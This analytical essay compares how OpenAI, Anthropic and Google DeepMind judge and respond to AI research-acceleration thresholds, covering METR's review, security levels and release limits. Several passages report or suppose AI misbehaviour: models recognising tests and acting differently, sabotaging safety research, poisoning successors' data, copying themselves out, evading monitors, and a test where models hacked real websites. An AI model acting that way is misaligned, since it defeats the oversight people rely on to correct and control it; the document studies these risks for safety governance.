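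The critic also argues that nobody could measure the lagging indicator reliably, because OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or explained how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. Even the best-studied trend is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the efficiency of the algorithms used in a model's initial training doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Improvements from later stages of training, which account for much of the recent progress, are even harder to measure.

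This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because a threefold margin of error could hide a doubling, while a fivefold change should stand out. A company can reduce the problem by measuring progress the same way every year, since a consistent error would largely cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. Even then, a higher multiple is easier to recognise and produces fewer false alarms, but leaves less time to respond.

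The critic proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's "time horizon" passes two months, which would avoid measuring the pace of progress. METR uses this term for the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and may still be too permissive. In effect, the proposal is a substitution test that replaces the job title with a task length, which makes it more precise than "superhuman" and allows a warning before research speeds up. It would also be expensive to run, because establishing how long people take on such tasks means paying skilled researchers for months of work.

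## How a company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold

Companies combine several kinds of evidence to judge whether AI could replace their researchers or has doubled the pace of their progress, because no single test can show either. They use scores on research tasks, surveys of their own staff, counts of what those staff produce, and the trend in capability from one model to the next. Anthropic has published the most about its process. It concluded that one model after another had not crossed its AI research threshold until 10 November 2026, when it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

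### Tests of research skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One example is the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to rewrite a small language model's training code so that the model learns as quickly as possible. METR (2026) used a low-budget version of this contest to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, before its release. METR also gave Mythos an open-ended research project to carry out and write up, and a test of conceptual reasoning. It had only ten working days for its own tests, so it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

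Benchmarks are most useful for showing that a model has not crossed a threshold. A model that cannot finish a few hours of engineering work will not replace a research team, but a model that can finish it may still be unable to choose a worthwhile project or notice when a project is failing. This limitation mattered little while models kept failing the tests. By August 2026, however, Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated, meaning they no longer registered gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with METR's tests of public models. The abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

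Scores can also be too low. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques that improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. A newer worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

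### What staff report and what they produce

People who work with a model every day can judge things that no benchmark covers, such as whether they would trust it with a month-long project. Anthropic surveyed some of its staff for its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR disliked how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

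Staff estimates have since risen sharply. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system in October 2026, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure would measure how fast people work, but Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast the models improve.

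Output is easier to count. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff ship, as of the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what that rise implies for the speed of research, but notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

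In a simple case, researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, they could finish at most twice as many projects and ship at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the proportions have changed, and staff now write a lot of code that they would not have bothered with before.

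Some of that code is valuable. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff now try far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. But staff would have tried their most promising ideas first, so the added experiments are probably worth less than the earlier ones. The increase in code output is therefore probably larger than the gain in research, although nobody can say how much larger without knowing what the extra code was for.

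### The developer's own pace

Google DeepMind argues that a developer's own experience with a model is stronger evidence in AI research than in other areas. When a company tests whether its model could help to build a weapon, an outsider might later get more out of the model than the testers did. In AI research, a leading developer can use its own research speed as evidence, because no outsider is likely to try harder to speed up that research with the model. The developer has expert staff, a huge supply of chips and a strong commercial reason to use the model well. If the model has not sped up the developer's research, it probably would not speed up AI research for someone who stole it.

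The argument is sound for models a company has used for some time. It is weaker for a new model, because staff need time to learn what it can do, and then it takes more months for their faster research to produce a better successor. A company could honestly report that its pace of progress has not changed when its newest model could already change it. The argument also assumes that the company can measure that pace.

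The usual measure is a trend in overall capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so analysts can compare models too strong for the easy tests with models too weak for the hard ones. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line through the earlier models and another through the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, the rate of progress has doubled.

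A chart of public launches can miss an acceleration that is already under way, because a company may use a model internally for months before release or never release it at all. Conversely, a single unusually large model can raise the later scores and make a one-time jump look like a lasting change of pace. Even when progress has sped up, the cause cannot be determined from the slope alone.

### Anthropic's rulings up to August 2026

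Anthropic's early decisions were straightforward. Anthropic (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 did not cross its threshold, which was then the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. The company still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as practice for when a model crossed the threshold and such a report became mandatory. It asked METR to review the report.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold either, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. This was sensible, because if a company takes the precaution before it is sure that a model has crossed the threshold, less depends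 on a subjective verdict and the company has less reason to skew it.

The February risk report went further and argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's review, published in May, accepted that conclusion but not the argument for it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The absence of such reports becomes evidence only after months of public use, so a company cannot rely on it before release. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up substantially before AI could automate all of it.

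The threshold changed before the next report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which requires the pace of progress to double relative to two baselines, took effect on 8 July 2026. The August report assesses Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, a week later. The revision may well have been justified, but it made the threshold harder to meet just before the company judged whether its models had met it.

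The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model, identified only as Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Because its clearest benchmarks were saturated, Anthropic relied partly on "leading indicators", measures that should change before finished models show faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's finding that these indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold and that the risk was low, though with less confidence than before.

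Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping progress at the faster pace afterwards. The two claims are compatible because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A burst of hiring might raise the pace for a while, but something else would have to keep growing to sustain it.

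### METR's review

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report and a broader study of how fast the company's research was moving. For the study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

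This was far more access than METR had weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it removed nothing. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the missing material affected METR's findings.

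METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

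The review's most awkward finding for Anthropic was a difference between the public and private versions of the same report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but as METR suggested, "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

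Later estimates vary widely, even for the same company in the same few months. Some come from system cards, the documents a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how the figures in Anthropic's cards rose during the autumn. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong redraws METR's chart to allow for a one-time jump when the first Mythos model appeared.

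| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August report, public version | Less than 2 times | Leading indicators up to 15 July |
| Anthropic, August report, private version | 1.97 times | METR's calculation from one leading indicator |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | As reported by Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, later Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times | Capability trend with fewer internal models |
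| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, including unreleased models |
| METR, other statistical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | AECI |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times | Capability trend across the industry |
| dprkay | 1.63 times, after a one-time jump | METR's chart |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times | AECI, interviews and redacted evidence |

METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. So the chart alone cannot show that progress has doubled. METR based its overall judgement on more than the chart. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

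METR's baseline may also be too slow. It compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy uses the company's fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. If that pace was faster than the one in METR's comparison period, the multiple that counts for the threshold is smaller than 1.9.

METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, but it considered this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another.

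That guess matters because progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Suppose that progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be running at 1.2 times the old pace, and the actual pace would be

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times

the pace without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, likewise arrive at 1.7. On METR's central figures, then, Anthropic had roughly met one half of its test and narrowly missed the other, by a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

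Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the evidence more boldly. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, and thinks the threshold looks already crossed. Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. With growth in computing power unchanged, work on better algorithms must go perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple economic model, that work depends equally on labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*:

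pace of work on algorithms ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With *C* fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and staff need more and more help to keep up the pace.

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in their polls. The match is weak support, since both numbers are rough and Cotra's assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce chips. If Cotra is right, though, the staff surveys were less misleading than they seemed, because they measured a different quantity, one that would have to be very large to produce even a doubling.

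### The November filings

The reports in early November 2026 that Anthropic might soon meet its own threshold came from its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In the first version, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven acceleration, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it.

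On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The next day, a second amendment to the S-1 said that Anthropic had determined that the threshold had been met, "based on what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic was still assessing the data and considering the implications.

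As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The card concerns one model, whereas the filing relies on a provision in the policy that covers a doubling the company only expects. That provision is useful in a warning system, given that Anthropic had already missed one acceleration while it was happening. The drawback is that safeguards in these frameworks usually attach to a particular model, and here Anthropic crossed a threshold without naming a model.

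The determination is also the hardest of Anthropic's rulings to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its study but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so investors reading the prospectus learned of the crossing before readers of the safety policy. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 after an update on 2 December, so the wording of the threshold has not changed since the company said it had met it.

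### Who should judge

In all three frameworks, the company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did in November when it placed GPT-6.2 Astra above its High threshold. The company knows the model best, and for AI research it also holds nearly all the evidence. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out from public launches how quickly its unreleased models were improving.

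One argument against self-assessment is that the company has a stake in the result. Crossing a threshold can mean expensive security, slower releases and awkward questions from governments. In late 2026, Anthropic also had to consider a share offering, which its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as raising roughly $56 billion to $63 billion for the company. It is hard to say how the offering affected its incentives. Some investors would welcome news that AI was doubling the pace of research, others would worry about the restrictions that might follow, and a company that misleads either group can face legal liability. Using judges with no stake in the sale would at least remove this source of doubt.

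The August report is better evidence for using outside judges. As far as METR's review shows, nothing in its public version was false, but it gave readers a firmer "no" than Anthropic's own analysts had written down. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This may catch errors, but a model can hardly judge independently whether it and related models are safe.

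Anthropic's rules allow its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the Trust for not requesting one in August. METR later reviewed two sections, but under arrangements with the company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can answer factual questions, such as whether a public statement matches internal data, when staff began using a model, or whether a jump in computing power explains faster progress. METR answered some of these questions at Anthropic, and its work changed the public version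 of the August report.

Evaluators cannot settle questions that the data leave open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Even full access would not show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Evaluators can test whether a forecast is reasonable but cannot confirm it until the models exist. METR's findings also cover only Anthropic, and the industry-wide figure of 1.4 suggests that the company may not be typical.

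Giving evaluators access still leaves the public with little to examine. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is legitimate, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could also serve as instructions. An auditor with a legal duty to the public, or a government body cleared to read everything, could check METR's reasoning without publishing the redacted evidence.

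Such a body would also have to work quickly. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic was by then progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in about seven months. The company had already told investors that it might be about to cross the threshold.

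## The security that crossing the threshold calls for

When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, its policy did not by itself commit the company to a particular level of security. Under its 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required defences able to stop a foreign government from stealing the model. Anthropic still recommends such defences, but for the whole industry to adopt. Google DeepMind asks for stronger security for AI research than for any other danger it covers, while OpenAI asks for the same security at all its High thresholds.

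In the table below, ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's scale of safeguards. The SL numbers come from the RAND scale, which grades security by which attackers it should stop.

| Danger | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (2025) | Anthropic's advice to the industry (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, lower threshold | High controls | ASL-3 | No lower threshold | SL3 |
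| AI research, upper threshold | Not yet defined | At least ASL-4 | Roughly SL4 | SL4 |
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower threshold | High controls | ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ |
| Biological and chemical weapons, upper threshold | Not yet defined | ASL-4 expected | Roughly SL4 | No upper threshold |
| Cyberattacks | High controls; upper level not yet defined | Under study | No threshold | SL2+ |
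| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | SL2+ |

### What the levels involve

OpenAI applies the same security controls to any model that reaches a High threshold, whether in biology, hacking or AI research. Employees get access only to what their jobs require, and several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Security staff are on call around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls regularly. The controls already apply during development, which makes sense because a model can be stolen before it is released.

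The list follows general standards for corporate and government computing, such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. OpenAI requires tests in which staff or contractors play the attacker, but does not say how capable that attacker should be. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control is in place without learning whether a foreign intelligence service could get past them. OpenAI had not written a security standard for its Critical thresholds by April 2025, and said it would halt development of any model that reached one until it had.

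Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic wanted to be highly protected against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state hackers who target many organizations at once. It did not aim for this protection against state hackers who single out the company, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources. ASL-3 therefore comes close to RAND's SL3, but does not cover the insiders best placed to steal a model. Anthropic expected the standard to occupy 5–10% of its employees. If it could not meet the standard, or find a stopgap that gave equal protection, it would delete the model's weights.

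Under Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 security, an employee who needs temporary access to the weights has to confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Work computers run only approved software, and specialists sweep the offices for listening devices.

ASL-4 was supposed to stop state-level thieves. Anthropic promised to explain later what it involved, but in 2026 it abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models because it considered them too rigid. Anthropic now asks developers at the AI research threshold to make an argument about state-backed thieves, which would probably require security near SL4. GovAI notes that Anthropic itself commits only to pursuing the relevant goals on a public list.

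Anthropic's promises about weapons are firmer. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. In practice those protections also cover a model's AI research abilities, because the same weights contain all of its abilities, but they would not stop a determined state.

Google DeepMind gives examples of security measures for each of its levels. At SL2+, a company might have a team devoted to insider threats, check its training data for signs of tampering and search continuously for intruders. SL3 adds measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone and make it harder to move data out. At SL4, the company would also isolate the weights and better protect its data centres. Google DeepMind says its own security may commonly exceed what it recommends, but does not state which level it has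 reached.

### Why Google DeepMind asks for more

Google DeepMind's security levels largely depend on who would gain from a stolen model and whether they could steal it. A model that helps make biological weapons would be most useful to groups with few resources. Such groups are unlikely to defeat good corporate security, so SL2+ should be enough, even though the harm could be immense. State hackers might well want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders can automate their work too, and Google DeepMind does not think the remaining danger justifies stronger security. It expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly, which would leave society time to respond.

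The difference in recommended security between AI research and these other dangers was even larger until April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of GovAI, reports that earlier versions of the framework recommended only SL2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The author welcomes the change but complains that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

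For AI research, the concern is that a thief could use a stolen model to build more dangerous ones. If the stolen model could fully automate research, there might be no effective defence against the results, so Google DeepMind recommends SL4 despite the "substantial innovation costs". For the lower level, where a model accelerates research, it recommends only SL3, because a thief who took only the weights would lack the tools and procedures behind much of the speed-up.

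This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about biological weapons. A stolen research model would most benefit those with large data centres to run it in, mainly states and big companies. SL3 should stop criminals and disgruntled employees, who could do little with such a model except sell it, but it is not meant to stop the leading state hacking groups. Google DeepMind's recommendation would therefore leave the model exposed to theft by some of those best able to use it.

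The missing tools and procedures would slow those thieves down, but perhaps not for long. Much of the surrounding system is software, which an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to copy. A state with good engineers could also rebuild the system with help from the stolen model. SL3 would still prevent many thefts, including sales by insiders. But the case for stopping at SL3 depends on how hard the system is to reproduce, and Google DeepMind offers no evidence of how hard that would be.

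Timing is also a problem, because isolating a company's most important systems can take years, while a model that speeds up research may, within months, help produce one that automates it. Google DeepMind sets its alert lines only slightly below each threshold, so a company that waited for the alert before starting work on SL4 would probably finish too late.

### Dangers that better security leaves in place

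Anthropic conceded in May 2025 that theft was not the main danger at its lower AI research threshold, in a note explaining why it had narrowed its ASL-3 standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic now also excluded any employee who had access to the systems that process model weights, or could request it, whether or not a state was involved.

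Anthropic gave a different reason for each danger. With weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights added little to that risk. With AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by AI systems.

If theft matters little, it is reasonable to spend less on preventing it. But then it is hard to see why the AI research threshold called for ASL-3 security at all. The exclusion also overlooked tampering, since an employee with privileged access could alter a model without stealing it. Anthropic's 2026 advice to the industry does cover such insiders.

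Under the 2025 policy, crossing the lower threshold would have required a report on the risk of sabotage in addition to security measures.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports the view that sabotage is mostly a separate problem. Mowshowitz lists eight ways the report says a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. In one, the model copies itself out of the company, which strong security could help to prevent. Most of the others involve damage from inside, which protection against theft would do little to prevent. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code, poison the training data of its successors or run unauthorised copies of itself. It might also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions within governments.

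These attacks call for close monitoring, and Anthropic's record is mixed. Mowshowitz cites a test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. In the August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

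Some security measures help with both problems. Limits on access, logs and a second person's approval restrict a model working as an agent much as they restrict an employee. But the RAND scale mainly measures protection against people trying to steal weights, so two companies at the same level could differ greatly in how well they watch their own models. Google DeepMind admits in a footnote that RAND did not design the scale for AI research and misalignment, and says it uses the scale because nothing more useful exists.

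Security does even less to address progress that is too fast for oversight to keep up with. The controls required at OpenAI's High threshold would allow more time for oversight only by slowing the company's own researchers.

### What high security costs

Strong security is more disruptive for AI research than for most other dangerous abilities. A company can restrict a model's dangerous biology abilities to a few staff without much affecting everyone else's work. A model that is good at AI research is useful because researchers and thousands of AI agents can use it all day, with access to code, data and chips. Every approval step slows them down, and an isolated network cuts them off from outside software and information.

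Some of that delay might be welcome, because it gives safety staff more time if research is moving too fast for oversight. But a company that bears the delay alone may lose ground to rivals, and its safety work could suffer as a result. Security would also be a clumsy way to control the pace, because it slows safety research as much as work that makes models more capable.

Google DeepMind has a second objection to acting alone. It says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them. As an invented example, suppose that three companies have equally useful models and that each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one model gets out is:

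1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 49%

If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only modestly:

1 − 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 37%

If all three do so, it falls to about 6%. A company acting alone would achieve even less if thieves switched to an easier target.

The example depends on the models being interchangeable, and they may not be when one company has just crossed an AI research threshold. If its model is well ahead of the others, thieves have no equivalent target, so protecting that model is very valuable. The objection also applies only to theft. Protecting a company's own training runs from tampering makes its next model safer even if its rivals are careless.

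Anthropic suggests that cooperation could reduce the cost. It would base the required security on the strongest likely attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so companies and states that had joined one would not have to guard their model weights against one another. An agreement might therefore allow weaker security, although a company would need great confidence in it before lowering its defences.

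### Anthropic's moonshot projects

Anthropic has responded to the cost problem with research projects it calls "moonshot R&D for security", which aim to find out whether unusually strong defences against the best-resourced attackers are practical. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven candidates from February 2026, including continuous vetting of staff in sensitive jobs and a system that would let researchers use models without direct access to the weights. Anthropic began work on two projects in April.

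The first was a small-scale imitation of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly limited outside connections. Anthropic wanted to know which components it would need, how long they would take to build and how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to finish the first phase by 15 May, but moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. At the same time, it said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". Since Google DeepMind includes isolation of the weights in its description of SL4, Anthropic was probably at least one or two years from SL4 in May.

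By October, Anthropic (2026) was more optimistic. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of goals its policy refers to, reports that the company had built prototype environments, run work in them to test the effect on productivity, and started adding the necessary controls to its real systems. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which is probably easier than isolating research, where staff constantly change the code. Anthropic had given little attention to the corresponding physical security, and the public update gives no figure for the loss of productivity, the number other companies would most need.

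The second project addresses the risk that an attacker could secretly alter one of Anthropic's models after training or replace it with another. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company also added digital signatures to all the text its models produce internally, and these have caught one harmless fault. The method could expose a substituted model but not a misaligned official one, because the official model's output would come from the correct weights.

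Anthropic also considered identifying its most valuable algorithms and finding ways to protect them, but did not initially choose this measure. Stolen algorithms could speed up a rival's research even if the weights were never stolen. If Google DeepMind is right that much of the acceleration comes from the system around a model, that system deserves protection too.

The roadmap's remaining security goals have later deadlines. Anthropic aims to have its planned logging of AI development in place by 1 January 2027 and hopes to complete most of a long list of general security improvements by 1 July. In the roadmap, it considered automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met the threshold, about seven weeks before the first of these deadlines and nearly eight months before the second.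 The announcement rested partly on models still to come, so Anthropic may finish some of the work before they arrive.

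## Limits on release and internal use, and the exceptions to them

A company that has secured a model's weights must still decide whether to let customers or its own staff use the model and whether to keep training a stronger one. The three frameworks differ more on these decisions than on security. At its High threshold for AI research, OpenAI lists no specific safeguard required before release. Google DeepMind requires a safety case. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment only in certain competitive situations.

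### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI asks for different precautions depending on the area in which a model reaches High:

| Area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse by customers | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
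| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI sets a condition on internal use for hacking but not for AI research (the last row), even though a model that is good at AI research does much of its work inside the company. The reason is that a model that could break out of its sealed environment or get around monitoring would weaken the company's precautions against every other danger. But a model that helps to write the monitoring software could also weaken those precautions, without being a skilled hacker.

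The gap is probably narrower in practice. A model that can do AI research is likely to be good at finding software flaws too, so it may reach High in cybersecurity and have to meet that area's conditions. OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High in any area, explaining why the model will not cause severe harm by itself. OpenAI suggests five grounds: the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, its values rule out the harm, it reliably follows instructions, oversight would catch the harm, or the model lacks the necessary access.

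Some of these arguments apply poorly to an automated researcher, because it is meant to work alone for long periods and needs access to code and computing power. OpenAI would have to rely mostly on oversight and on evidence about the model's aims. One test of oversight that OpenAI suggests is to train a deliberately hostile model and see whether the monitors detect what it does.

OpenAI promises more generally not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. In biology, that harm is a terrorist attack. OpenAI names no comparable harm for AI research at the High level, so the promise adds little there.

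### What happens at Critical

At the Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is the toughest condition any of the three companies currently attaches to AI research. To resume, OpenAI would also have to maintain adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model.

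However, the word "development" does not clearly cover internal use. If OpenAI stopped improving a model but let staff use it to build the next one, research could keep accelerating. OpenAI probably means to cover such use, since the heading above its rules for Critical models mentions internal use, but the rules refer only to development.

So far, only Astra's hacking skills have tested the Critical rule. In August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that the model was Critical and planned to slow its development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) described what followed as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

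OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a selective pause. The company reported stopping reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Many other tasks involving Astra also stopped until staff could move them to better isolated systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it already met the stricter requirements.

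It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because the Hugging Face breach had given OpenAI a separate reason to stop. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding in September, it presented the safeguards under which it intended to release the model. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the threshold, but Astra reached it before the update.

A Critical finding in AI research might therefore lead to a partial pause and stronger safeguards rather than a long halt. OpenAI could keep Astra off the internet and still use it for much of its ordinary work, but a partial pause would be harder to design for an automated researcher because its ordinary work creates the danger.

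### OpenAI's rules for each stage

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI added conditions that do not depend on its AI research threshold. In September, it argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The rules it published on 18 November require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which it had called an "aspirational north star" seven weeks earlier.

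OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

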